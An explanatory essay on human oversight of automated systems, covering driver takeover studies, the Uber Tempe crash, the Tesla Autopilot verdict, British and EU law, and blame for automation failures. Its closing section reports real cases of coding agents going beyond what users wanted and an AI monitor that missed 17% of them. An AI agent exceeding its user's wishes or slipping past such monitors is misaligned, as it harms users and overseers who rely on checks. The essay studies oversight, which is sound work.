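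Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton studied non-emergency takeovers in a 2017 experiment. They asked 26 people in a simulated automated car travelling at 70 mph to resume control when they were ready. People who had only been watching the road took about 4.5 seconds, and people who had been reading took about 6. The slowest needed more than 20 seconds. A 10-second limit would therefore be long enough for the typical driver in this experiment, but a designer also has to plan for the slowest.

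These times record when a driver touches the controls, which is easier to measure than how well the driver then uses them. In 2013 Christian Gold and colleagues compared warnings given five and seven seconds before an obstacle. Drivers given five seconds acted sooner but drove worse, braking more and checking their mirrors less. The quick takeovers a manufacturer advertises might only reflect late warnings.

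Natasha Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers in a simulator took 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after the automation switched off. At 70 mph, a car travels more than a kilometre in that time. Drivers steered more steadily when the automation switched off at regular intervals than when it switched off because they had looked away.

Even a driver who is holding the wheel and watching the road may not act. In 2018 Trent Victor and colleagues published a test-track study of 76 drivers who supervised a car that drove itself almost perfectly for half an hour. The car then failed to avoid an obstacle in its lane, either a stationary car or a large rubbish bag. Twenty-one drivers (28%) hit it while looking straight at it. Reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers had told them about the system's limits. Many had expected the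 car to deal with the obstacle. These drivers were paying attention but misunderstood what the car would do, so a longer warning would help only if it made clear that the car was not going to act.

### Six seconds in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle, a modified Volvo XC90, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was the car's only occupant. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the automation and the operator were doing.

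| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg and classes her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Lidar, a laser scanner, classes her as an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "unknown" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classes her as a bicycle, and soon predicts that it will stay in the next lane | Looking down |
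| 1.5 | "Unknown" again, partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | "Bicycle", fully in the car's path; too late to steer; suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking ahead |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

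The sensors had detected Herzberg in good time, but the software could not predict her path. As she walked steadily across the road, the software repeatedly changed her classification. Each time, it discarded its record of her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It assumed that an unknown object would stay still and that a vehicle or bicycle would probably follow its lane, so it treated most of these objects as stationary. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and it was not designed to allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

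Uber had also limited what the car could do in an emergency. Its engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so they had it wait one second whenever avoiding a collision required hard braking. During that second the system checked the danger and the operator could take over, but the car didn't alert the operator. If the danger remained, the car braked hard only if that would prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began slowing gently, even though harder braking would have softened the impact.

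The Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking might have saved Herzberg, but Uber had set them to switch off whenever its system was driving, partly because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of her movements. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact. Automatic braking alone would have prevented the collision in 17 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but a British research centre got similar results on a test track with a crash dummy.

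NTSB's conclusion that an attentive operator would "likely" have been able to avoid the crash or soften it is reasonable. NTSB thinks that even a careful driver might not have seen Herzberg until the car came out of a curve, 3.9 seconds and 243 ft before impact, and it calculates that the driver then had 1.9 seconds to start braking. That seems too short, because a car braking to a stop covers about half the distance it would cover in the same time at constant speed. With the braking that police measured at the site, the Volvo needed only about 70 ft to stop from 44 mph, so the driver had about two and a half seconds to see Herzberg and react.

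Vasquez spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down at the console. She looked there 23 times in the last three minutes, and earlier, on the same stretch of road, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. Her personal phone was streaming the talent show *The Voice* throughout the trip. The NTSB calls her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. Her glances are much better evidence of complacency than the crash itself, since hardly any standard of sensible monitoring would allow a driver to look away for 26 seconds at that speed.

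The NTSB also criticises Uber. About five months before the crash, the company stopped putting a second employee in each car, which allowed it to run more cars, and gave the remaining operator a tablet for logging events. It had cameras pointed at its operators but seldom reviewed the video. In the 11 months before March 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones, dismissed nine and retrained the others. It found no reason to check on Vasquez, who had driven the route 73 times and received a performance award.

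### Probation for the operator and no charge for Uber

The local county attorney's office had worked with Uber before, so it asked a neighbouring county to decide whether to charge anyone. That county's attorney, Sheila Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company in a one-page letter that gave no reasons. She sent the case back and recommended that an expert work out what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen. Stanford CIS's *Uber Not Criminally Liable In Death Of Woman Hit By Self-Driving Car* quotes the law professor Bryant Walker Smith, who warned that the letter "doesn't exonerate Uber".

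A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in August 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", which was to watch the road.

There is a good case for holding Vasquez responsible. Uber had trained its operators to look out for people crossing in the middle of the road, using motorised dummies on a closed course, and she and others told investigators that they often met such pedestrians. She therefore had reason to foresee the danger and could have prevented the collision by doing her assigned job. She seems to meet Porter and colleagues' conditions for blame. She is an imperfect example of a moral crumple zone because she could take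 control of the car whenever she chose.

In *Defendant's Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause*, her lawyers, Kratter and Morrison, argued that prosecutors should have compared her with another person monitoring an automated car, not with the driver of an ordinary one. They also said she did not know that Uber had switched off the Volvo's safety systems, or that Uber's software made no allowance for jaywalkers. They denied that she was watching the show. At her sentencing, the defence said she had been reading work messages on a company phone while the show played on her own phone, on the passenger seat. She had earlier told the NTSB that she was using the tablet, but records show no interaction with it at the time.

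The lawyers' comparison is fairer, although it may not have helped her much. A reasonable monitor will sometimes miss things, but few people would expect one to spend a third of the trip looking down. If the messages were for work, her employer shares more of the blame for her distraction, but she was still not looking at the road. Widen and Koopman object more broadly that the prosecution ignored complacency as an excuse. That argument is stronger for a driver who glances away briefly than for one who does so repeatedly.

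The decision not to charge Uber is harder to defend. Stamp (2024), in *The Reckless Tolerance of Unsafe Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, argues that prosecutors should have charged the company with negligent homicide, an offence for which Arizona's courts and legislators have supported punishing corporations. Uber had a phone ban and a training programme, and it had an engineering reason for each of its braking decisions. But those decisions made the car depend on the operator in the situations it handled worst, and the company then removed the second operator and seldom checked on the remaining one. Polk wrote her letter eight months before the NTSB published its findings. A jury might still have acquitted Uber, but the plea meant that no criminal court examined how much the company had contributed.

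Another remedy would be to put fewer people in this position. In *Autonomous driving, accidents and fatalities…where does responsibility lie?*, Morgan and colleagues write that regulators should minimise the situations in which responsibility falls on someone in "monitoring mode", or require effective prompts.

### Cameras that watch the driver

Many Level 2 cars have monitored their drivers by sensing small forces on the steering wheel, which shows that a hand is there but not where the driver is looking. A camera can follow the driver's head and eyes. The American motoring association AAA found in 2022 that systems with cameras alerted inattentive drivers sooner than systems that relied on steering-wheel sensing.

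Since July 2026 the European Union has required every new car to have a system that warns distracted drivers. Above 50 km/h, it must warn a driver who has looked down for about three and a half seconds. In Tempe, such a warning would have sounded roughly 2.5 seconds before impact, leaving Vasquez less than a second and a half to look up and brake hard enough to stop. A warning would have been more useful earlier in the trip, by interrupting her 26-second glance. A supervisor who received those warnings could have called her in.

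Manufacturers have been slow to make such monitoring strict. In March 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, rated the safeguards of 14 partial automation systems. It judged 11 poor, two marginal and one acceptable. None met all of its requirements for monitoring the driver.

Drivers also adapt to being monitored. In another IIHS study that year, 14 people drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month. They learned how long they could go before a reminder appeared and became quicker to silence it, but they also spent more time on other things between reminders. That car monitored the steering wheel. A camera would be harder to get around with a quick nudge, but drivers could still learn to look up every three seconds without taking much in. A camera also would not have flagged the 21 drivers in Victor's experiment who were looking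 at the obstacle they hit. There is therefore good evidence that cameras get people off their phones, but much weaker evidence that they make sure drivers will step in.

### Benavides v. Tesla

In 2025 a federal jury in Miami had to decide how much Tesla was to blame for a crash involving its Autopilot system. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, as they stood beside the SUV.

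The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot was defective and that Tesla had failed to warn drivers properly. They said Tesla had designed the system for controlled-access motorways but let drivers switch it on elsewhere, and had led drivers to expect too much of it. In closing, their lawyer said that even the name "Autopilot" misled people, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*. The jury also heard Elon Musk's public claims about the system. McGee testified that he had trusted the technology too much and had expected the car to warn him and brake if something was in the way.

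Tesla replied that McGee alone was to blame. He was speeding and had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. He had also admitted that the crash was his fault. Tesla said that no car on the market in 2019 would have prevented the crash.

The jury found Tesla 33% at fault and McGee 67%. It valued the losses at about $129 million, but Tesla had to pay only its own share, which was $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which brought Tesla's total to about $243 million. McGee had settled with the plaintiffs separately. Tesla had turned down a chance to settle for $60 million before the trial, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over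 Autopilot crash* (2026).

The division of fault is easier to defend than either side's full position. McGee relied on Autopilot, but he also held the accelerator down while he wasn't looking. Still, the case for limiting where drivers could use Autopilot holds even if they are careless. If Tesla had blocked it on that road, McGee would have known he had to steer, and he might have left the phone on the floor. Nobody can be sure of that, which is one reason to assign Tesla a minority share. The punitive award is more questionable, because it is almost five times Tesla's share of the compensation and requires far worse conduct than an ordinary design mistake.

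In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. According to Insurance Journal (2026), she wrote that the evidence at trial "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, which had not ruled by August 2026 and could still overturn or reduce the verdict.

Several outside groups filed briefs supporting Tesla that July. In *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects to a duty "to adopt non-standard automotive features", such as the restrictions the plaintiffs wanted. This is a fair concern if juries start deciding after a crash how a car should have been designed, but requiring only common features would reward an industry for failing to fix a known danger. Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages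 to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the court applied that limit to Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, the company would owe about $170 million in all.

### Britain's answer: immunity until the demand runs out

Widen and Koopman ask what should happen to a Level 3 driver if the car crashes just after asking the driver to take over. American law has no general answer, and a court could hold the driver responsible even for a crash that happens while the automation is in control. A civil jury can divide fault by percentage, but a criminal court must either convict the driver or acquit.

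The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* settles much of this in Great Britain for vehicles that the government has authorised as self-driving. The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge" while the automation is engaged, and cannot be prosecuted for the way the vehicle drives. If the vehicle needs help, it issues a "transition demand", which tells the person to take control within a set period. The immunity lasts until that period ends, after which a person who ignored the demand can be prosecuted as a driver would be.

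If an authorised car had sounded its first alert 0.2 seconds before impact, as Uber's did, its user-in-charge would have been immune because the period for taking over would not have run out, and the same would be true if the car had never asked. Responsibility for how the vehicle drives falls on a company, which SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*, a law firm's guide, calls the authorised self-driving entity (ASDE). The ASDE faces regulatory penalties if the vehicle breaks the rules. Uber's car would not have qualified because it was an unauthorised prototype that needed constant supervision.

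The immunity covers only the driving, not the condition or qualifications of the person in the seat, so someone who is drunk or unlicensed can still commit an offence. It doesn't protect drivers of Level 2 cars, so McGee would have been fully responsible under British criminal law. The Act also makes it an offence to market driver assistance in a way that could make people think it is self-driving.

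Responsibility is harder to judge just after a takeover. Suppose the car has steered into a dangerous position and the driver takes control just before it hits something. Part 2 of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), protects the driver if the collision results from what the vehicle did earlier, unless it also results from the driver's failure to drive as "a careful and competent driver" would. Drivers in Merat's study steered unsteadily for more than half a minute after taking over. A court would have to decide whether to compare such a person with someone who has been driving all along, or with a careful driver who was reading a few seconds earlier. The second comparison makes more sense, because the Act lets people stop watching the road.

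The length of the transition period also matters a great deal. The Act requires the government to make it long enough for the person to prepare and take over, and to ensure that the vehicle copes safely if nobody responds, but the Act doesn't specify a number of seconds. If the period were based on the average in Zhang's review, many people could be prosecuted for responding too slowly. Eriksson and Stanton's results suggest that some would miss even a 10-second limit.

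The immunity did not come into force when the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* became law in May 2024. The Act's official online text still marks some provisions as "prospective", meaning that they have not taken effect. In 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the whole scheme into operation in the second half of 2027, with trials of driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026. British drivers who take their eyes off the road can't rely on the immunity until it is in force and the government has authorised their vehicle, whatever the car can do.

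## Laws that require human oversight, and whether a person can provide it

Britain's rules for self-driving cars let a person stop watching once the government has decided that the car can drive itself. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, requires that someone be able to watch, understand and stop AI systems that it classes as high-risk, which include software for hiring, lending and policing, as well as many medical devices. The Act therefore relies on abilities that pilots, students and doctors often lacked in experiments.

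### What the overseer must be able to do

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official online text of the rule as amended in July 2026, requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The purpose is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the Act's other safeguards. The design must enable the people assigned to oversight, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do the following:

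- understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely or over-rely on the output automatically
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar

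Few laws name a psychological effect that people must keep in mind. In Skitka's experiment, explaining the bias to students reduced their commission errors but not their omission errors. Awareness may therefore help a radiologist more when software puts a false mark on a scan than when it fails to mark an abnormality. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, also doubt that authorities can enforce a duty of awareness. An inspector can check that the manual contains a warning about the bias, but not whether the radiologist remembers it at the end of a long shift.

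The Act has a stricter rule for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by matching faces on camera to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each reviewer would accept a false match 30% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, both would accept it only 9% of the time. But both reviewers see the same pair of similar faces and the same suggestion from the system, so they will often make the same mistake, and the real figure will be closer to 30%. The Act also lets EU or national law waive the second check for police, border and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate, although a false match can do great harm there.

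Article 14 does not apply directly to most of the machines in the accidents described earlier. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that in aviation, the Commission only has to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes rules on AI safety components. The Act treats cars similarly. A stop button would often be little use in an aircraft or a car, because a crew whose autopilot disconnects still has to fly the aircraft.

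### The provider's duties and the deployer's

The Act divides the work of human oversight between the provider, usually the company that develops the system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. For breast-screening software, these might be a software company and a hospital. Before selling the system, the provider must build oversight measures into it, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

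According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must assign human oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the support they need. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months in most cases. If the deployer has reason to think the system poses a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities.

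The law mentions automation bias only in the provider's duties. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that focusing on providers does not properly address how design and context cause the bias. The hospital decides how many scans a radiologist reads in an hour and whether anyone complains when they overrule the software. A provider could state in its instructions how long a proper check takes, and the hospital would have to follow them. But a provider that asks for ten minutes per scan will lose sales to one that asks for two.

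Neither article imposes a duty on the overseer personally. The Act's fines target the companies and organisations, and whether an overseer who misses an error is negligent depends on national law.

### Rules postponed to 2027 and 2028

None of these duties is binding yet. They were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

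Standards matter because the phrase "effectively overseen" gives engineers little guidance. But the delay also increases the number of systems that may never have to comply. The rules cover a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date, and the provider may keep selling new units of an unchanged model. A private clinic could therefore buy scan-reading software in 2029 that was not designed to meet Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

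The amendment also weakened a general duty to train staff. Organisations that provide or use AI must now take measures to support their staff in learning about it, but no longer have to ensure that staff know enough. The separate requirement for trained overseers of high-risk systems remains.

### When the advisory itself is defective

A patient harmed by a wrong advisory before 2028 may look instead to the revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved that date one day earlier. On 5 December 2026, the directive did not yet apply to any product.

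The directive covers software but does not treat information as a product, according to the recital reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*. A wrong recommendation is information, so a claimant would sensibly argue that the software is defective because it gives such recommendations. Article 7 helps with claims about warning systems, because a court assessing a product meant to prevent damage must consider any failure to do so. Spain's Supreme Court had reasoned similarly about TCAS when it held the makers liable for an unclear guide. Under Article 10, a court presumes a defect if the product breached a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Once the high-risk rules apply, a patient could try to use a breach of Article 14 to trigger this presumption.

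Each country has to write the directive into its own law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished with less than four months left before the deadline. Five countries, including Spain, had made no known public progress. An injured person generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so claims in a country that misses the deadline may start under the old rules.

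### Green's case against oversight rules

In 2022 the researcher Ben Green argued that laws requiring human oversight can make things worse. He surveyed 41 policies on government algorithms, such as programs that score defendants or benefit claimants. Some policies restricted decisions made solely by machine, some required that officials keep their discretion, and others required "meaningful" human involvement. All of them depended on officials being able to correct the algorithm, and Green thinks the evidence is against this. In a 2019 experiment by Green and Yiling Chen, people used a risk score to help them make predictions about defendants and loan applicants. They could not judge the score's accuracy or their own, and they did not rely on the score more when it performed better.

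Even if officials can't correct the algorithm, the promise of oversight still has an effect. An agency can justify adopting a system that would be hard to defend on its merits by pointing out that an official has the last word. When the system causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame that official. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court used a similar justification when it allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score at sentencing. The company kept the score's workings secret, but the court allowed its use partly because judges remained free to disagree with it.

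Green proposes requiring the agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the justification and evidence before the agency could use the algorithm.

His evidence is strong against any rule that just puts a person next to a machine to catch its mistakes. It doesn't justify the broader claim in *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, that "there is no evidence that it actually works". In Sivaraman and colleagues' sepsis study, physicians who saw an AI's recommendation chose the best treatment more often than they would have by always following it.

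The claim that oversight rules legitimise bad systems is plausible but harder to prove, because a survey of policies can't show what agencies would have done without those policies. The claim also applies less to the AI Act than to many of the policies Green examined, because the Act has separate requirements for accuracy, data and risk management. A provider therefore can't lawfully sell an inaccurate system just because a person will oversee it.

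### Five conditions that can be tested

Other researchers reply that oversight fails for reasons an organisation can identify in advance. Sarah Sterz and colleagues proposed in 2024 that an effective overseer needs enough power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that suit the role. Gaube and colleagues add organisational factors such as time, resources and clear responsibilities. In practice, an overseer also needs skill.

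| Condition | What Articles 14 and 26 require | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The overseer can understand the system's limits and interpret its output | Ask overseers where the system will fail, and compare their answers with its record |
| Time | Nothing explicit, though "necessary support" might include it | Time a proper check, and compare it with the time the workload allows |
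| Authority | The overseer can override or stop the system | Follow some overrides and see whether colleagues or managers reverse them |
| Skill | Competence and training | Plant known errors and count how many the overseer catches |
| Motive | Nothing explicit | Make objecting easier, and see whether overrides increase |

An employer can easily undermine the two conditions that the Act leaves out. For example, requiring reviewers to correct every error they flag, as in Beck and colleagues' data-labelling study, takes up their time and gives them a reason not to object.

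Markus Langer, Veronika Lazar and Kevin Baum examined in 2025 how an authority could check compliance with oversight requirements. A checklist is cheap, but a company can meet every item on it even if its overseers catch no errors. Testing real overseers is more informative but expensive, and the results may not hold at another hospital or after a software update. Langer and colleagues do not think there is a simple way to avoid this trade-off.

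Measuring how reliably a person catches a system's errors requires many errors. Suppose a hospital plants 20 errors and a radiologist catches 16, or 80%. The radiologist's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. Waiting for natural errors would take much longer, since a system that is wrong 1% of the time produces 20 errors in about 2,000 cases. But people may look harder when planted errors make mistakes more frequent. Airports have faced this problem for years, because they insert false images of weapons into the X-ray pictures that their baggage screeners see.

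A test also has to count the correct outputs that the overseer wrongly overturns. Suppose a system is wrong in 20 of 1,000 cases, and the overseer corrects half of those errors but overturns 1% of the 980 correct outputs. The overseer fixes 10 errors and introduces about 10, so oversight brings almost no net benefit if all mistakes are equally harmful. A more accurate system leaves fewer errors to correct, so fewer wrong overrides are enough to cancel the benefit.

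Gaube and colleagues suggest that the person who sees each output share oversight with others. A radiologist might correct a single report, while a developer looks for a decline in accuracy over several weeks and a compliance officer can order retraining. This would suit errors that can't be seen in a single case, such as a slightly higher miss rate for one group of patients, but it would come too late for the first patients affected.

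Green and his critics disagree less than they appear to on the main practical point. Green wants evidence that oversight works before an agency relies on it, and his critics have described what that evidence would look like. The AI Act requires a design that enables oversight, but neither article specifies how many errors an overseer must catch.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where people attribute responsibility to someone who had limited control over what an automated system did. She published her main article on the idea in 2019. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

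One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel had gone out, which meant only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was closed. They then reduced the flow of emergency cooling water, which made the accident much worse. The operators made a mistake, but the design of the light contributed to it.

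The idea of a moral crumple zone is useful as long as one checks whether it fits each case. It predicts that blame will settle on the nearest operator, but the Swiss court in Bülach convicted managers, and a French court convicted Airbus and Air France 17 years after the crash of flight 447. Operators can also deserve some of the blame, as the Tempe operator probably did. Identifying a moral crumple zone means comparing the blame a person received with the control they had, and the five conditions are a reasonable way to measure that control.

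### Experiments on blame

In a 2020 study, Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people to judge imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. A person and a machine shared control of the car, with one driving and the other able to step in. When only one of them made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the person or the machine. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than they otherwise would have. Awad and colleagues worried that juries would therefore be too lenient towards faulty automation.

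Niek Beckers and colleagues came closer to Elish's idea in 2022. Their participants recognised that partial automation had made a driver less able to avoid a crash, but still blamed the driver most. This suggests that jurors may still blame a driver after automation complacency is explained to them, because people can accept that a task was unreasonably hard and still condemn the person who failed at it. Real juries hear more evidence, however, and the one in the Benavides case assigned a third of the fault to Tesla.

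In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) examined overseers' sense of responsibility. The 274 participants each watched ten 40-second videos from a delivery drone that flew itself. When the drone got into trouble, for example in bad weather, a sound signalled that the participant had to take over. Ten seconds later the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. The participant had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI greyed out unsuitable actions, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the participant's group. In the final round the drone crashed whatever the participant did.

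Participants who had only one available action made the best decisions in the first nine rounds, but they felt the least responsible for a drone crash. They also felt that they knew less and had less influence on the outcome. Participants with two options felt no less responsible than those with six, but they did not make better decisions.

Participants' ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly between the groups, and their ratings of the AI's responsibility differed only between the groups with one option and six. So an overseer who merely confirms the machine's choice may feel less responsible without thinking that the developer is more responsible.

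The difference may have another cause. Participants with more options chose wrongly more often in the earlier rounds, so they had crashed more drones through their own mistakes and had better grounds for feeling responsible. A study in which every group crashed equally often would separate the effect of having a choice from that of choosing badly.

Faas and colleagues warn designers against adding a choice that makes no difference in order to make overseers feel responsible. Their own study included such a choice. Participants could always reject every action, but this could not save the drone, and they did it in fewer than 2% of decisions. The study measured only the overseers' feelings, and Beckers's results suggest that outsiders may still blame a person who had little control.

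### Can a harm have nobody to blame?

A moral crumple zone puts the blame on the wrong person. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a different problem, the responsibility gap. He argued that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can control it and predict its behaviour. A machine that keeps learning changes the rules it acts on, so at some point neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do. Nobody can then fairly be held responsible for the harm it causes. Society has to give up such machines or accept that nobody will be responsible for some harms.

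Several philosophers deny that a responsibility gap exists. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller (2016) compare an autonomous weapon with a bridge. Engineers can't predict which bridge will fail, but regulators can decide how reliable bridges must be. Builders are to blame if they fall short of that standard, and regulators are to blame if they set it too low. Nobody is to blame for a failure within a properly chosen tolerance. Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp (2023) similarly argue that a harm is either blameless or the indirect fault of designers, manufacturers or regulators. They think attention should go to whether the machine's risk is morally acceptable. Daniel Tigard (2021) points out that holding someone responsible can take several forms, so people can still demand an explanation or a change of conduct when blame would be out of place.

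The bridge comparison works well for most automated advisories. The maker of software that reads scans can't predict which tumour it will miss, but can measure how many it misses and tell the hospital. Matthias asks for more foresight than responsibility usually requires. A surgeon who operates drunk is to blame for the injury even without foreseeing which artery they would cut.

The comparison is weaker when nobody has measured the risk. A bridge has a known load, while a general-purpose AI may receive tasks that its developer never tested. The developer can be blamed for selling it untested, but if testing every task is impossible, it is unclear how much testing would have been enough. Regulators could reduce this uncertainty by setting standards. Even when people are responsible in principle, it can be impossible to prove in court that any one of them is guilty, because dozens may each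 have contributed only a little. No-fault product liability could at least compensate the victim.

### Tracking and tracing

In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control over an autonomous system. Under the "tracking" condition, the system's behaviour must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. Under the "tracing" condition, the outcome must be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or using the system who understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for it.

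Neither condition requires a person to be able to override the system. Uber's test car had an operator who could brake, but it failed the tracking condition because its software did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, though its designers certainly had a reason to avoid hitting them. A well-designed automatic brake might track that reason better than any supervised system, with no person involved at the time.

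Tracing explains why naming a responsible person in a procedure is not enough. Boeing relied on pilots to correct MCAS, but before the Lion Air crash it had left the system out of their manuals. The pilots could not understand a system they had never heard of, so responsibility traces back to the people who designed and approved it. Article 14 partly follows the same logic by requiring providers to make a system's limits understandable.

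Tracking is harder to apply when people's reasons conflict. A hospital may want scans read quickly, while the radiologist wants more time for difficult ones. Software that responds perfectly to the hospital's wishes could be under somebody's control and still be bad for patients. Applying the condition therefore requires someone to judge whose reasons are relevant, and no engineering test can determine that.

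### Approving what an AI agent does

An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, for example by editing files and running commands on a computer. Developers often have the agent ask permission before a risky step. The user can then veto that step, much like the participants in the drone study could. A coding agent is not normally a high-risk system under the AI Act, but the request for permission relies on the same idea as Article 14.

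In March 2026 Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, reported that users approved 93% of its permission requests. Careless and careful users could both produce this rate. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 requests are harmful. Users who reject 70 at random will stop one or two of the harmful ones. Users who read everything may stop all 20, and reject another 50 because they have changed their minds about what they want. To tell the two groups apart, a developer would have to plant harmful requests in a safe test environment and count how many of them users approve.

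The five conditions still give reason for doubt. Users have plenty of authority, since they can refuse a request or stop the agent. But a beginner may not understand a command that an experienced programmer would, and even the programmer sees only one step and may not know what the agent plans to do next. Refusing also delays work that the user wants finished. If a proper check takes 30 seconds, checking 1,000 requests takes more than eight hours, which removes much of the benefit of using an agent.

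Many users stop checking individual steps as they gain experience. In a study published in February 2026, Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code approve all of its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They may have learned to watch the overall work and step in when it goes wrong, which could be a better use of their attention. But an interruption comes after the agent has started, and Anthropic did not report how many harmful actions either group missed.

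Approvals would be more useful if there were fewer of them. In the same study, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If the same share applied to the 1,000 requests, a user would have eight irreversible actions to check, which would take four minutes. An AI classified the actions for this estimate, so a developer would first need to know how many irreversible ones the AI had missed.

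Anthropic has instead offered an automatic check, in which a separate AI model reviews actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. In the company's tests, the check mistakenly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Nobody can tell whether the check is safer than asking users without knowing how many of those 52 cases the users would have approved.

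When a user approves a command that deletes a company's data, the developer can blame the user for approving it. Under Porter and colleagues' conditions, the user deserves blame only if they could have foreseen the deletion. A clear warning that the command would erase the database would be strong evidence that they could, but a vague approval request among hundreds of harmless ones would not. The developer also knows how often users approve requests. It is in much the same position as Boeing was when it relied on pilots to respond correctly, except that the developer can test its assumption on users every day.
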